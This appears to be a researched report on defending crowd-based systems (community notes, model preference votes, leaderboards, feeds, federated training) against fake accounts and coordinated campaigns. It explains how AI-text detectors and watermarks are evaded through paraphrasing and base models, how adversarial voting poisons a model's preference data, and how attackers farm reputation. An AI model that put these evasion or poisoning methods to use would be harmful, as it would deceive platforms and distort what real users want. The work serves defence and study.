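X has since added a check that Selvam and colleagues developed. X asks a random sample of contributors to rate a note and calculates a separate score from their ratings alone. If this score differs too much from the one based on everybody's ratings, the note cannot appear as helpful. An attacker can no longer count on all ten accounts being sampled to rate the chosen note. If the sample is 1% of contributors, the attacker needs about a hundred accounts for each one selected, which raises the cost about a hundredfold, to about $3,000. This figure comes from the cost model and has not been tested. Several of the researchers work on Community Notes at xAI, X's parent company, so they had the access to deploy the check but also have an interest in its success.

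### Preference data and leaderboards

AI companies also train their models on votes, which they collect by showing people several answers and asking which is best. Earlier work had shown that when each new model trains on the outputs that users of the previous one liked, honest choices steer the models towards what users want. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) examines what happens to this process if a rival company pays people to choose badly.

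A simplified loop shows how the effect of fake votes builds up. Suppose a model produces styles A and B equally often, users choose between two outputs at a time, and the next model copies the mix of outputs they choose. When the two outputs differ in style, honest users choose A 80% of the time. If a quarter of the users are fakes who always choose B, A still wins 60% of these comparisons and gradually takes over, though more slowly than it would without fakes. If 44% are fakes, A wins only 45%. Its share of outputs falls from 50% to 47.5% after one round, which might look like noise, but to about 12% after 20 rounds. B gains share once fakes cast more than 37.5% of the votes, the same share that would cancel the lead of honest voters who are right 80% of the time.

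An attacker may need less manipulation if it chooses carefully which outputs to promote. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* presents attack algorithms for a company with a limited budget and reports that even small, targeted manipulation could gradually pull a model away from what its users wanted. The paper leaves defences to future work.

Leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena use visitors' votes to rank models from different companies. A visitor sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. Selvam and colleagues cite two 2025 studies, by Huang et al. and Zhao et al., which showed that strategic voting can artificially raise a model's rank.

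Rigging a leaderboard is tempting because the margins between models can be small. Suppose a leaderboard ranked models only by the share of contests they won. A model that had won 5,000 of 10,000 contests would need about 205 extra wins to overtake one with a 51% record. If the site paired 100 models at random, each would appear in only one contest in 50, so an attacker would have to go through about 10,000 contests to vote for the model 205 times, though votes against its rival would also help. Hiding the models' names protects the ranking only if the attacker cannot recognise the model from its answers.

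## Detecting common control from content and behaviour

Once fakes have got in, a defender can try to find and remove them before counting the rest. This filtering only has to remove enough fakes for honest contributions to be the majority again.

### The catch rate a filter needs

Suppose that *h* honest contributions and *f* fakes arrive. The filter removes a share *c* of the fakes (its catch rate) and wrongly removes a share *e* of the honest contributions (its false-alarm rate). That leaves *f*(1 − *c*) fakes and *h*(1 − *e*) honest contributions, so the honest ones are a majority if

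*f*(1 − *c*) < *h*(1 − *e*)

or, rearranged,

*c* > 1 − (*h*/*f*)(1 − *e*)

The table applies this to 1,000 honest contributions and a false-alarm rate of 2%. The last column is for yes-or-no votes by honest people who are each right 70% of the time. For the right answer to win, the remaining fakes must then number fewer than the honest voters' lead, which is 40% of the remaining honest votes (70% minus 30%).

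| Fakes | Catch rate for an honest majority | Catch rate for the right answer to win |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 35% | 74% |
| 5,000 | 80% | 92% |
| 20,000 | 95% | 98% |
| 100,000 | 99.0% | 99.6% |

If an attacker sends ten times as many fakes, the defender must cut the share it misses to a tenth to keep the honest majority. Suppose there are 1,000 honest contributions and the filter wrongly removes 2% of them. The rest can outnumber almost 9,800 fakes if the filter catches 90% of the fakes, and almost 98,000 if it catches 99%. False alarms have much less effect on the majority. Against 20,000 fakes, raising the false-alarm rate from 2% to 10% raises the required catch rate only from 95.1% to 95.5%, though it removes 80 more honest contributions.

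A detector's catch rate has to hold for the fakes that arrive in practice, which may not resemble the ones used in testing. An attacker who can run the same detector can discard every text it catches. If it catches 90%, the attacker needs about ten attempts for each fake that passes, and a generative model can produce them with little effort.

### Machine-written text

Many filters try to detect whether a machine wrote a text. In mid-2026 Epoch AI, a research group, tested three commercial detectors on passages of about 500 words. The human passages came from 99 authors and predate 2022. Three recent language models wrote the rest, either from a short request or in imitation of one of the authors. The last column shows the result of the catch-rate formula for the imitations.

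| Detector | Human texts flagged | Plain AI texts missed | Imitations missed | Imitations that 1,000 honest texts could outnumber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% | 9,900 |
| GPTZero | 0% | 1% | 11% | 9,300 |
| Originality.ai | 4% | 0% | 18% | 5,400 |

These results are good, and an attacker who made no effort to disguise the fakes would need a very large number of them. The detectors did worse on scientific writing, where they missed 24% to 29% of the imitations. At a 25% miss rate, about 4,000 fakes would leave enough undetected to match a thousand honest texts.

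Many contributions are also much shorter than 500 words. Chicago Booth's *Do AI Detectors Work Well Enough to Trust?* describes a study in which Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas tested the same three products on about 2,000 human passages and AI versions of them. All three were less accurate on passages under 50 words, and many posts and reviews are that short. The study also tested a free detector built on RoBERTa, an older language model, which wrongly flagged about 30% to 78% of human texts, according to the University of Chicago summary *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (BFI, 2025). At 78%, only 220 of 1,000 honest contributions would pass the filter, and it would have to catch 85% of 1,500 fakes instead of 35%.

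People do little better than guessing at recognising short AI-written posts. In a Georgetown University study, 1,122 participants recognised AI-written posts about a 2024 presidential debate 58.6% of the time, according to UA.News' *Study participants recognized AI-generated posts in only 58.6% of cases*.

Rewriting weakens most detectors. In *Detecting the Machine* (2026), one detector's catch rate fell from 99.5% to 67.5% after a small language model rewrote ChatGPT's answers twice. If that detector also wrongly flagged 2% of honest texts, and all flagged texts were removed, 1,000 honest texts could outnumber about 196,000 fakes at the higher catch rate but only about 3,000 at the lower one. A single light rewrite had made the text easier to detect, because the small model added patterns of its own.

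Detectors that do well on unaltered text do not necessarily withstand rewriting. *Paraphrasing Attack Resilience of Various AI-Generated Text Detection Methods* (2026) reports that Binoculars, a free detector with a strong record, lost the most accuracy of those tested. In Jabarian and Imas's study, GPTZero missed around half or more of the texts rewritten with a commercial tool, while Pangram still caught nearly all of them. Changes with no deceptive purpose also reduce accuracy. *ARB* (2026), which introduces a set of matched texts for testing detectors, cites a study in which translating, summarising or paraphrasing ChatGPT's answers lowered trained detectors' accuracy by 12 to 13 points.

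Attackers who run their own models have more ways to evade detectors. *Humanized but Still True?* (2026) cites work showing that commercial detectors mistake text from base models for human writing. A base model is a language model before the extra training that turns it into a chatbot, and anyone can download one. The paper also cites evidence that text rewritten with guidance from a detector evades even robust detectors.

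### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden signal that a developer builds into a model's output. In one design, a secret key marks half of the vocabulary as favoured, and the model uses those words more often. If 70% of its words are favoured, compared with 50% in human writing, a 200-word text would contain about 140 favoured words instead of 100, which is more than five standard deviations above the human average. A 20-word post would contain about 14 instead of ten, and about one in 17 human posts of that length would have at least that many by chance.

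Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, point out that paraphrasing replaces many of the favoured words and that someone who runs an open model can remove the watermark altogether. If paraphrasing brought the share of favoured words down to 60%, the 200-word text would be less than three standard deviations above the human average. A platform that checks millions of texts would find thousands written by humans with a share at least that high.

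Watermarks therefore work best against people who use a commercial chatbot and make no attempt to hide it. Many of those people are honest.

### Honest people who use AI

Correctly detecting whether a text is machine-written does not establish whether its author is genuine. A hotel guest may ask a chatbot to polish a review of a real stay. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) reports that real campaigns are also using more generative AI, often without saying so. Conversely, paid human writers may produce fakes.

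The catch-rate formula shows how much this matters. Suppose that a share *u* of honest contributors use AI and the detector treats their texts like any other generated text. The number of honest contributions that survive is then

*h*[(1 − *u*)(1 − *e*) + *u*(1 − *c*)]

A detector that catches 95% of generated text and flags 2% of human text would pass 980 of 1,000 honest contributions if none of the honest contributors used AI. That is enough to outnumber the fakes that pass when almost 19,600 are submitted. If a third of the honest contributors used AI, about the share of Prolific participants who admitted doing so for open-ended questions, 670 contributions would pass, enough to withstand almost 13,400 fakes. If they all used it, 50 would pass, enough to withstand just under 1,000 fakes. In that last case the detector removes the same share of honest and fake contributions, so the ratio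 between them stays the same however accurate it is.

If a third of honest people use AI, the filter can still restore an honest majority, but it does so by excluding almost all of those who do. People who write in a second language may be especially likely to use a chatbot, so the honest people who remain may not hold the same views as the original group.

Researchers disagree about what a detector should do with mixed texts. *Humanized but Still True?* cites results from *ARB* in which two free detectors caught 91% to 94% of directly generated text but only 15% to 31% of human text that a model had rewritten. Missing the rewritten text is a failure if the aim is to find every use of AI, but it may be an advantage for someone trying to protect an honest majority, since the ideas came from a person. However, an operator could have a model rewrite one human text a thousand times, and these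 detectors would miss most of the results. The defender needs to know whether the contributions share a controller or a source.

### Reports that share a source

Bara proved that the text of reports cannot always show whether they are independent or copied. For example, two matching reports that are each 70% accurate justify 84.5% confidence if they are independent, but only 70% if one is a copy of the other. The best compromise is about 77%, which is wrong by about seven percentage points in either case.

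If the defender does know that reports share a source, it can work out how much they are worth together. Bara splits the error in each report into two parts. One part comes from the source and affects every report based on it. The other comes from the reader. Averaging many reports shrinks the readers' part but leaves the source's part untouched. If *r* is the correlation between the errors of two reports, then *m* reports are worth as much as

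*m* / (1 + *r*(*m* − 1))

independent ones. The formula is exact when errors follow a bell curve and every pair of reports is equally correlated. In Bara's experiment with invented company memos, *r* was 0.33, so 32 reports on one memo were worth about 2.8 independent reports. No number of reports could be worth more than 1/*r*, or about three.

That is why the language model's pooled estimates were so overconfident. With 32 reports, its 95% ranges were right only 26.3% of the time, because the calculation counted about three reports' worth of evidence as 32. When Bara used a calculation that allowed for the shared memo, the rate stayed between 85% and 94%.

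The remaining shortfall arose because one model had produced all the reports and tended to misread a given memo in the same way each time. The correlation between these reading errors was 0.72. Allowing for them as well raises *r* to about 0.81, so 32 reports are worth only about 1.2 independent ones. With this correction, the ranges contained the true figure 94% to 95% of the time. Bara tried it after the simpler correction fell short, but estimated the correlation from a separate set of memos, so the improvement is not just due to fitting the data. The result still comes from one small model and one type of document.

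A defender who doesn't know which reports share a source might guess from how similar the reports look. Bara tested a filter that grouped reports by the similarity of their explanations. Each of 200 invented cases had four reports, based either on one memo or on four independent ones. A program replaced the explanations with stock phrases that were either alike or different, and left the estimates unchanged. Switching between alike and different phrases changed the number of groups the filter found by 1.4 on average, while changing the number of sources from one to four changed it by 0.04, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

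Adjusting the filter did not help. At every setting, the error rate was about 85% or higher for at least one of two mistakes: merging reports from different sources or splitting reports from the same source. The test was deliberately harsh, because the stock phrases contained no trace of the memos, while real explanations usually reveal something about their source. But an attacker can choose the wording of fakes, and the near-duplicate filters in Lee and Kim's tests also failed or raised many false alarms when a model varied the text.

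Records of where each report came from would be more useful than its wording, but Bara warns that these records have limits too. Contributors gain influence by hiding a shared source, so they have a reason to falsify the records. Two sources may also have a common origin that nobody recorded.

### Clone-robust weighting

A defender can avoid deciding which contributions are copies by making similar ones share their influence. Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus*, developed a method of this kind for news feeds, where a post's weight is its chance of appearing. The simplest version works as follows:

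1. Choose a measure of the distance between posts, such as how much their meanings differ.
2. Pick a radius and link every pair of posts that are no further apart than that.
3. Treat linked posts as clones if they are linked to exactly the same other posts.
4. Give every group of clones the same total weight, and divide it equally within the group. A post without clones is a group of one.
5. Repeat this for every radius from zero up to a chosen maximum, and average the weights.

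Suppose that a feed has ten unrelated posts, all further apart than the maximum radius, and an attacker adds 90 variations on one of them. If every post counted equally, the campaign would have 91% of the feed. If each variation differs from the original by at most a twentieth of the maximum radius, any two variations are at most a tenth of the maximum radius apart. At radii above that tenth, which make up nine-tenths of the range, the campaign is one group out of ten and has 10% of the weight. Even if it had all the weight at the smaller radii, its average could not exceed 19%. Sending 9,000 variations instead of 90 would not raise that limit.

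Averaging over many radii avoids relying on a single cut-off, which an attacker could stay just beyond. The method also guarantees that every post keeps some weight, that a small change to a post changes the weights only slightly, and that near-copies take little weight from distant posts.

Berriaud and colleagues proved a general limit on a campaign's share that does not depend on the number of copies. If the averaging treats all radii equally, the limit is the weight that the original and its neighbours had before the attack, plus

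2*n*²*s*

where *n* is the number of posts before the attack and *s* is the distance from the original to its furthest copy, as a fraction of the maximum radius. This limit is very loose. With 30 posts, it exceeds 100% unless *s* is below 1/1,800, so it says something useful only about copies that are almost identical. In simulated feeds of 30 posts, the method did much better than the proof requires. The campaign's share levelled off as the copies multiplied, at a height roughly proportional to *s*. The posts in these simulations were points on a plane, so no generative model was involved.

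The researchers also wanted to tell people why their posts had lost weight. They proved that the obvious method, removing one post and measuring how much weight the others gain, cannot work consistently for rules that, like this one, assign weights from a network of links. If such a rule treats equivalent posts alike and confines the effect of clones to their neighbourhood, there is always some network in which removing a post makes another post lose weight. Removing a link causes a similar problem. One would expect the two posts it joined to gain weight in the same proportion, because they have become more distinct, and nearby posts not to gain relative to distant ones. No rule that confines the effect of clones to immediate neighbours can always satisfy both expectations.

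Berriaud and colleagues therefore measure sharing by adding a clone of a post and seeing which other posts lose weight. This gives consistent explanations. But for the rule to always show more sharing between posts whose neighbourhoods overlap more, clones have to affect posts up to twice as far away. These results limit how well a platform can explain the weights, but they don't limit how well it can resist copies.

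The more serious harm is to honest people who agree. In one simulation, the feed included six similar posts from independent users, and the method reduced their weight as well as the attacker's. Berriaud and colleagues accept that any rule of this kind must reduce the weight of both if the distances do not distinguish real agreement from coordination. If a thousand residents independently report that their tap water is brown, their posts may have a thousand evidence roots, but the method would treat them almost as one post.

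The problem is worse for yes-or-no votes, because all the "yes" votes are identical, and so are all the "no" votes. Weighting them by content would produce a tie however many votes each side received. The method makes most sense for showing a range of views, as in a news feed, and least for counting supporters. It also leaves the attacker free to make the fakes less alike, which generative models make easier. Berriaud and colleagues suggest measuring how differently accounts behave instead of relying on text alone.

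### Linking accounts by behaviour

Investigators of social media campaigns already compare behaviour. The details vary, but the usual method has four steps:

1. List what each account did, such as the links it shared, the accounts it reposted and the times it was active.
2. Score every pair of accounts by how much their lists overlap, giving more weight to rare items than to popular ones.
3. Compare the scores with what would happen by chance, or with the scores of ordinary accounts that have similar interests.
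4. Keep the unusually strong connections and look for dense groups, in which accounts have many more connections to each other than to anyone else.

Suppose that 10,000 accounts each share 20 links in a week, chosen at random from the same 10,000 links. There are about 50 million pairs of accounts, and about 35,000 of them would have two links in common by chance. It would be surprising if even one pair had five. An investigator who treated two shared links as suspicious would therefore flag tens of thousands of unrelated pairs, while five shared links would be strong evidence of common control.

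The choice of comparison group matters at least as much as the arithmetic, because real users don't choose what to share at random. Football fans share the same match reports, often within minutes of each other, so a comparison with pure chance would make fan clubs look as if they were under common control.

The choice of cut-off can greatly change the result. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* looked for campaigns that repeated nearly the same text. It linked tweets with a similarity of at least 0.9 and grouped them with a standard algorithm. Among tweets about #StopTheSteal, a campaign that falsely claimed fraud in the 2020 US election, it found 14,213 campaign tweets, but only 2,276 in groups of five or more. A model that paraphrased each tweet more freely could keep many of them below 0.9. Links and timing don't depend on wording, so they are harder to disguise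 by paraphrasing.

### The fox8 botnet

Yang and Menczer used shared links to uncover a network of Twitter accounts that appeared to post text written by ChatGPT. When ChatGPT refused a request, it often described itself as an "AI language model", and some operators posted the refusal without noticing. Yang and Menczer therefore began by searching for the phrase in tweets from October 2022 to April 2023, and found 9,112 accounts that had posted it.

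The phrase was a poor detector. In a sample of 100 accounts, 76 probably belonged to people quoting or discussing ChatGPT. But some of the remaining accounts kept linking to the same three suspicious websites, including fox8.news. A search for all accounts that linked to any of these sites found 1,140, most of which promoted cryptocurrency.

To check that the accounts belonged together, Yang and Menczer compared them with the 7,972 other accounts that had used the phrase, which at least shared an interest in AI. Replies linked 0.2% of pairs within the fox8 group and 0.016% of pairs in the comparison group, so the fox8 accounts were about 12 times as likely to reply to each other. Each fox8 account also had about 14 followers within the network and followed about 13 of its members, with little variation, whereas in ordinary communities a few people have many followers and most have few.

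Checking accounts individually would have missed most of this. Many had stolen selfies and a believable mix of posts, replies and reposts, and most were over seven years old. Detectors of AI-written text could not reliably tell them from human accounts. Botometer, a tool from Menczer's laboratory that scores individual accounts, also failed, as he wrote in Salon's *Swarms of AI bots are threatening democracy* (2026).

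Menczer believes fox8 was only a small part of what existed, because a more careful operator would have filtered out the refusals. The method could find only networks whose operators made this mistake, so it reveals little about how common such networks were. Operators still make similar mistakes. In August 2026, an Argentine government official's post on X received replies that began with labels such as "Reply11", according to Diario Huarpe's *Manipulación digital*. The labels showed that the replies were automated, but did not identify who controlled the accounts.

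### Coordination by models

Older campaigns left clear traces partly because the people who ran the accounts did not care about the cause. *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* compared campaigns in many countries that posed as grassroots movements and found very similar patterns in all of them. It argues that paid workers put little effort into giving each account its own personality or habits, and that making them do so is expensive for employers.

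This explanation is much weaker when models run the accounts. A model can maintain a thousand personalities without the lapses that boredom causes in human workers, so better disguise no longer requires better workers. As early as 2022, *Artificial Social Media Campaign Creation for Benchmarking and Challenging Detection Approaches* showed that campaigns written with GPT-Neo, a small open model, could evade detectors that looked for sudden clusters of similar messages.

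But a campaign still needs its accounts to promote something. Menczer argues that agents with a shared objective often reveal it through their timing, their movement through the social network and how their stories develop, even when the accounts look different. FoolsGold relies on the same idea when it adds up updates over many rounds. An operator can hide the pattern by having accounts post at different times or mostly about unrelated subjects, but each account then contributes less to the campaign.

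Few published studies test coordination detectors against accounts run by current models. Fox8 used an early version of ChatGPT, and its accounts did little to avoid each other. It is therefore unclear how well the older detectors would work against operators who use models to vary their accounts' behaviour as well as their text.

### Artificial micro-campaigns

Detectors of AI-written text become more useful when investigators combine results across many messages. Suppose that a topic normally attracts 1,000 posts an hour, and a detector flags 10% of ordinary posts and 50% of generated ones. It flags about 100 posts in a normal hour, give or take ten. If an attacker adds 200 generated posts, the number rises to about 200, which is far outside the normal range. About half of the flagged posts are ordinary, so deleting them all would be a mistake.

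Grimme, Pohl and colleagues (2023) tested this approach in *Lost in Transformation* and found that unreliable classifiers could still detect campaigns that released a lot of generated content at once. Grimme (2026) extended this work in *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams*, published in *PLOS One* in November, by using a GPT model to write messages and inserting them into real streams of posts. The study tested several detectors on individual messages, then combined their results by time, user and topic. RoBERTa performed best, and the combined method recovered clear patterns from the artificial campaigns. RoBERTa performed poorly in Jabarian and Imas's study, but the two results are compatible because its accuracy depends on the texts used to train it.

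Grimme then applied the method to posts from the 2024 US presidential election and found increasing amounts of AI-generated content and coordinated activity across users, periods and emerging topics. These results are harder to interpret than those of the controlled tests, where the researchers knew which messages they had inserted, because nobody has a reliable list of the generated posts in the election data. More ordinary people were also using chatbots by then, and a popular event can lead many of them to post about the same topic at once. The study is good evidence that the method can find a burst of generated messages, but weaker evidence about who was behind the bursts in the election.

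A small or slow campaign would also be harder to find. If the attacker in the example spread the 200 posts over 40 hours, each hour would have only two or three extra flags, well within normal variation. Counting flags per user instead of per hour could still reveal accounts that repeatedly post generated text, but not a campaign that uses each account only once or twice.

### Genuine campaigns that look coordinated

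Real movements also coordinate. A charity may email 5,000 supporters to ask them to object to a planning application, and include a suggested text and a link. Their messages will arrive at about the same time, use similar wording and link to the same page, so every step of the behavioural method will connect them even though they come from different people.

Whether a defender should discount residents who all rely on the same charity's report depends on what it is counting. If a council wants to know how many residents object to a building, it should count each of them. If it wants to know whether the building would flood, it should count their objections as one source of evidence. It should not count a fake network of 5,000 accounts in either case. Shared behaviour shows that accounts have something in common, but not whether that is a controller, a source or a cause.

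Even a fairly accurate detector will wrongly flag many genuine groups if covert campaigns are rare. Suppose a platform examines 1,000 dense groups, of which 50 are covert campaigns. A detector that catches 90% of the campaigns and wrongly flags 5% of the other groups will flag 45 campaigns and about 48 genuine groups.

Investigators can reduce false alarms by acting only on strong evidence. *Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity* (2024), a study of accounts active before the 2024 US election, used a detector of AI-written text that rarely flagged legitimate users. In validation tests, 87% to 97% of the posts it flagged were AI-generated. Such a detector suits a researcher who wants to describe a campaign, but it may not catch enough fakes to restore an honest majority. If a filter catches 30% of 1,500 fakes and 97% of its flags are correct, it removes 450 fakes and about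 14 of 1,000 honest contributions. The remaining 1,050 fakes still outnumber the 986 honest contributions.

### Access to platform data

Behavioural detection needs data that only the platforms hold in full. Yang and Menczer could search Twitter's archive and download up to 200 recent posts from each account, along with lists of the accounts it followed. Soon afterwards, Twitter ended free access for academics. Menczer writes that researchers no longer have the data they need to detect and monitor such networks, and that the US government has cut funding for the research. He wants regulators to guarantee researchers access to the data.

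Some of the institutions that did this work have also shut down. Renée DiResta told taz (*Falschinformationen vor US-Zwischenwahl*) that the Stanford Internet Observatory, where she studied election disinformation until 2024, was gradually wound down after a congressional investigation and a lawsuit. Even before that, she said, platforms had taken no action on 60% of the cases in the Observatory's report.

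Platforms still remove networks themselves. In mid-October 2026, X said it had suspended more than 13,000 accounts linked to suspected campaigns from Russia, Iran and China, according to Steinfeld's *Russland unter Verdacht*, a report for the German broadcaster ZDF. A count of suspensions provides neither of the numbers required for the catch-rate formula. Without the underlying data, outsiders cannot check how many of the suspended accounts belonged to real people or how many fakes X missed.

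## Controlling who counts: identity, cost, trusted data and random sampling

A defender who relies on detecting fakes has to keep up with however many an attacker sends. The defender can instead ensure that sending more contributions brings little extra influence. It can admit each person only once, require money or other resources for each identity, compare contributions with trusted data, or choose for itself whom to ask.

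### One credential per person

A personhood credential is a digital certificate showing that its holder is a real person. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) requires that each issuer give a person at most one credential, and that nobody be able to use the credential to trace what that person does online, even if the issuer and the websites pool their records.

A website therefore has to detect repeat registrations without learning who is registering. The user's device sends a zero-knowledge proof that it has a valid credential, without revealing which one. It also sends a pseudonym that is always the same for that person on that site but unrelated to their pseudonyms elsewhere. A second registration produces the same pseudonym, so the site can refuse it. This keeps out invented people as long as getting a credential requires a physical step, such as visiting an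 office or obtaining a passport, and nobody can forge the cryptography.

Adler and colleagues want several issuers, so that no single institution decides who may take part. This loosens the limit on identities per person. If a site accepts five issuers, 100 attackers who each collect all five credentials count as much as 500 honest people who use one each. But each person still has a limit, which a majority vote requires.

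The largest system of this kind is World, which scans people's irises. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) reports that World announced 6 million sign-ups in July 2024 and now has about 18 million verified people. The Canadian province of British Columbia issues a similar credential. EU law requires every member state to offer its residents a digital identity wallet by December 2026, and Porcelli proposes building on these wallets. An issuer would check a person's wallet, then sign a fixed number of tokens without seeing them. Websites could verify the signature, but the issuer could not recognise a token when someone spent it.

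If each issuer *i* hands out *k*ᵢ tokens per period, one person can appear on a site as at most

*k*₁ + *k*₂ + …

visitors in that period, adding up the issuers that the site accepts. This limit does not yet hold in practice. The current wallet design lets a user delete the pseudonym that an issuer knows and create another, and each new pseudonym brings a fresh supply of tokens.

### Issuers and exclusion

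A dishonest issuer can sign credentials for people who do not exist, and every site that trusts the issuer will accept those credentials. A licensing body poses the same risk when a site requires hospital credentials. Outside audits make such fraud harder to hide, and sites can stop accepting an issuer's credentials once someone exposes the fraud.

Issuers also have power over honest people. Adler and colleagues warn that a hostile government could silence dissidents by denying them credentials. Around 850 million people have no official identity document at all. In Porcelli's design, a state can stop someone from collecting new tokens by revoking their identity data, though tokens they already hold work until the period ends. The design also excludes people who lack a suitable device or live outside the EU.

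Privacy depends on more than the credential. If someone collects tokens and immediately visits a website, the issuer and the website may be able to guess who the visitor was by comparing times. The visitor's network address can also link visits to different sites.

Potential users of these credentials disagree about who should issue them. In a user study, *Personhood Credentials* (2025), some participants wanted a single issuer, such as the government, while others preferred several issuers that could notice each other's misuse of data. *Who Watches the Watchmen?*, a review of identity systems, notes that most such systems still get their legitimacy from central institutions such as national ID offices.

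### Sold and lent credentials

Idena, a blockchain project launched in 2019, verified people by having them all take tests at the same time, as Douceur's condition required. Nearly three years later, the project was in crisis. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) found that Idena had verified real people, but that hidden pools of accounts had quickly formed. "Puppeteers" controlled most of the pools and, at best, paid participants for periodically proving that they were unique.

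By May 2022, 23 entities controlled at least about 40% of the accounts. Three of them held about 19% of accounts and collected about 24% of the rewards, according to a forum post about the research, *The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood*. If each honest member answers a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, a group voting together needs about 29% of the accounts to cancel the honest members' lead, and the 23 entities had more than that. A better test of whether users were human would not have helped, because a real person was behind each account.

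No cryptography can stop a willing holder from lending a credential, as *zk-X509* (2026) points out. Storing the key in hardware that cannot export it helps, because the lender then has to hand over the device or operate it for the borrower. Legal liability may deter people from lending government-backed credentials. If each person can appear only once on each site, lenders also give up their own place, but people who never planned to take part lose nothing. Porcelli cites a study of a marketplace where AI agents hire people for tasks that include credential fraud, at a median price of $25.

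A verified person can also submit AI-generated content. Adler and colleagues accept this, but argue that one account does much less harm than a thousand that appear independent. This is a fair defence of using the credential to limit Sybils, but verified people can still rely on the same underlying source of evidence.

### The price of a majority

*The economic security of Proof of Personhood services*, an undated note, suggests judging an identity system by what an attacker pays for a second identity, a third and so on. If each extra identity costs *c*, the attacker needs *f* of them and success is worth *V*, the attack pays when

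*c* × *f* < *V*

If each identity costs $25, an attacker could reverse a one-point lead in a poll of 1,600 people with 17 fakes, for $425. Matching 100,000 honest voters would cost $2.5 million. A fixed price therefore protects large crowds much better than small ones, and does little to stop an attacker to whom the result is worth millions.

Contributors who leave a deposit lose it only if a filter flags them as fake. Suppose the deposit is $100 and the filter catches 30% of fakes and wrongly flags 2% of honest people. The expected cost is then $30 per fake and $2 per honest person. An attacker with 1,000 fakes must put up $100,000 but can expect to get $70,000 back. Honest people who cannot spare $100 stay out. Adler and colleagues raise the same objection to paid subscriptions, which they say burden people with low incomes most and also fail to deter the most profitable abuse.

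Proof of work requires each participant to spend computing time, instead of money, solving a puzzle for each new identity. If the puzzle takes five seconds of processor time, one processor can create 1,000 identities in 83 minutes. A harder puzzle would slow attackers down more, but it would exclude honest participants with slow machines, as Douceur pointed out.

Mosqueda González, Hasan and Brunie, in *Mitigation of Sybil-based Poisoning Attacks in Permissionless Decentralized Learning*, therefore charge participants in every round of training. Their protocol, SyDeLP, works without a central server or an authority that controls admission:

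1. Each participant trains the shared model and solves a puzzle tied to its key, its update and the latest shared record. It cannot solve the puzzle in advance or use one solution for two identities.
2. The participants who maintain the record discard updates without a valid solution.
3. They apply MultiKrum to the remaining updates and average the ones it selects.
4. A participant whose update was selected gets an easier puzzle next time, while one whose update was rejected loses some of its discount.

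The discounts spare honest participants some work, but Sybils can earn them too by behaving well. The designers therefore limited how fast the discounts grow. In training that lasts *T* rounds, a participant with *s* net selections does this fraction of the original work:

((*T* − α) / (*T* − 1))ˢ

An attacker who can solve *P* full puzzles per round can then have at most α*P* Sybils by the end. With 100 rounds and α = 2, each selection makes the next puzzle about 1% easier, and a participant selected every time ends up doing about 37% of the original work. An attacker who can solve 20 full puzzles per round can have at most 40 Sybils, even if they all behave perfectly until the end, but one with twice the computing power can have up to 80.

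The experiment did not test this bound. The researchers fixed the number of attackers at 33 out of 100 and left the blockchain for later work, so they tested how well MultiKrum handles a known minority. The task was to recognise spam text messages, and the attackers used swapped labels, reversed updates or random noise, but no generative model. SyDeLP generally did better than two other defences, but when the Sybils trained independently on swapped labels, every defence failed and the score for detecting spam was close to zero. Limiting the number of Sybils is therefore not enough if the aggregation rule cannot handle those that remain.

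### Reputation

A reputation system makes influence depend on past behaviour. Jia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenCLAW-Nexus*, designed one for federated training without a central server. After each round, at least three other participants test whether someone's update improves the model on public test images, and the majority decides whether to record a success or a failure. A participant's reputation is

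*r* = successes / (successes + failures)

where each older result counts 5% less with every new round. Newcomers start with one success and one failure, so *r* = 0.5. Reputation affects who gets to train, how much their updates count and how much weight their votes carry when the network accepts a new model.

In one test, 300 Sybils joined 1,000 honest participants and voted on new models. The network made the right decision 84.2% of the time when votes were weighted by reputation, 62.8% when each identity had to solve a five-second puzzle, and 47.6% when votes depended on a fixed initial stake. These figures come from single runs, but the differences are large.

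Reputation does not fully explain the result. Established honest participants have reputations above 0.85, but a new Sybil still has more than half the weight of an honest participant. To hold a third of the total weight against 1,000 participants at 0.85, an attacker would need 850 newcomers, compared with 500 if everyone had an equal vote. The system also keeps new identities out of the most important votes for 100 cycles, which may be a stronger obstacle.

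However, Jia and colleagues accept that they have not solved "reputation farming", in which an attacker's accounts behave well until their reputations are high enough to attack. Under the formula, a long-standing account with a reputation of 0.85 that began failing every test would lose 5% of its reputation per round. It would still outrank a newcomer after ten failed rounds. It would lose its vote only after 21, when its reputation fell below 0.3, which would give an attacker with a thousand such accounts plenty of time to do harm.

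The system also disadvantages honest participants. A new hospital with excellent data would start with the same reputation as a new Sybil. Reputations took about 50 rounds to separate when a fifth of participants were unreliable, and until then the method did about as well as plain averaging. The system also needs tasks with checkable answers, such as image classification. Someone has to judge the quality of a review or an essay, and a generative model can keep writing acceptable ones for thousands of accounts.

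### Trust graphs

Fake accounts can easily link to each other, but to link to a real person they have to persuade that person to accept. SybilGuard, a defence from 2006, used this difference to limit fake accounts, or Sybils, in social networks. A member checks a newcomer by following long random paths through the network from both their accounts, and accepts the newcomer if the paths meet. Paths that start among fakes usually stay there, because few links lead to real people.

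In a network of *n* honest members, SybilGuard admits at most on the order of √*n* log *n* Sybils for every link between a fake and an honest person, however many fakes the attacker creates. For a million members, that is around 2,000 per link. If ten members each accept one fake link, they could therefore let in about 20,000 Sybils, or 2% of the network. The guarantee requires honest members to be well connected, so the method may mistake a remote community with few outside links for a group of Sybils. The guarantee also assumes that attackers find it hard to form links with honest people, which is less likely to hold when an invented person can keep up a friendly conversation for months or when people accept any request.

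SybilGuard's designers recognised that a central authority could control Sybils more easily, for example by checking government-issued numbers. But, as Porcelli recounts, they thought it would be hard to find an authority that everyone in the world trusted, and that requests for sensitive information would put people off.

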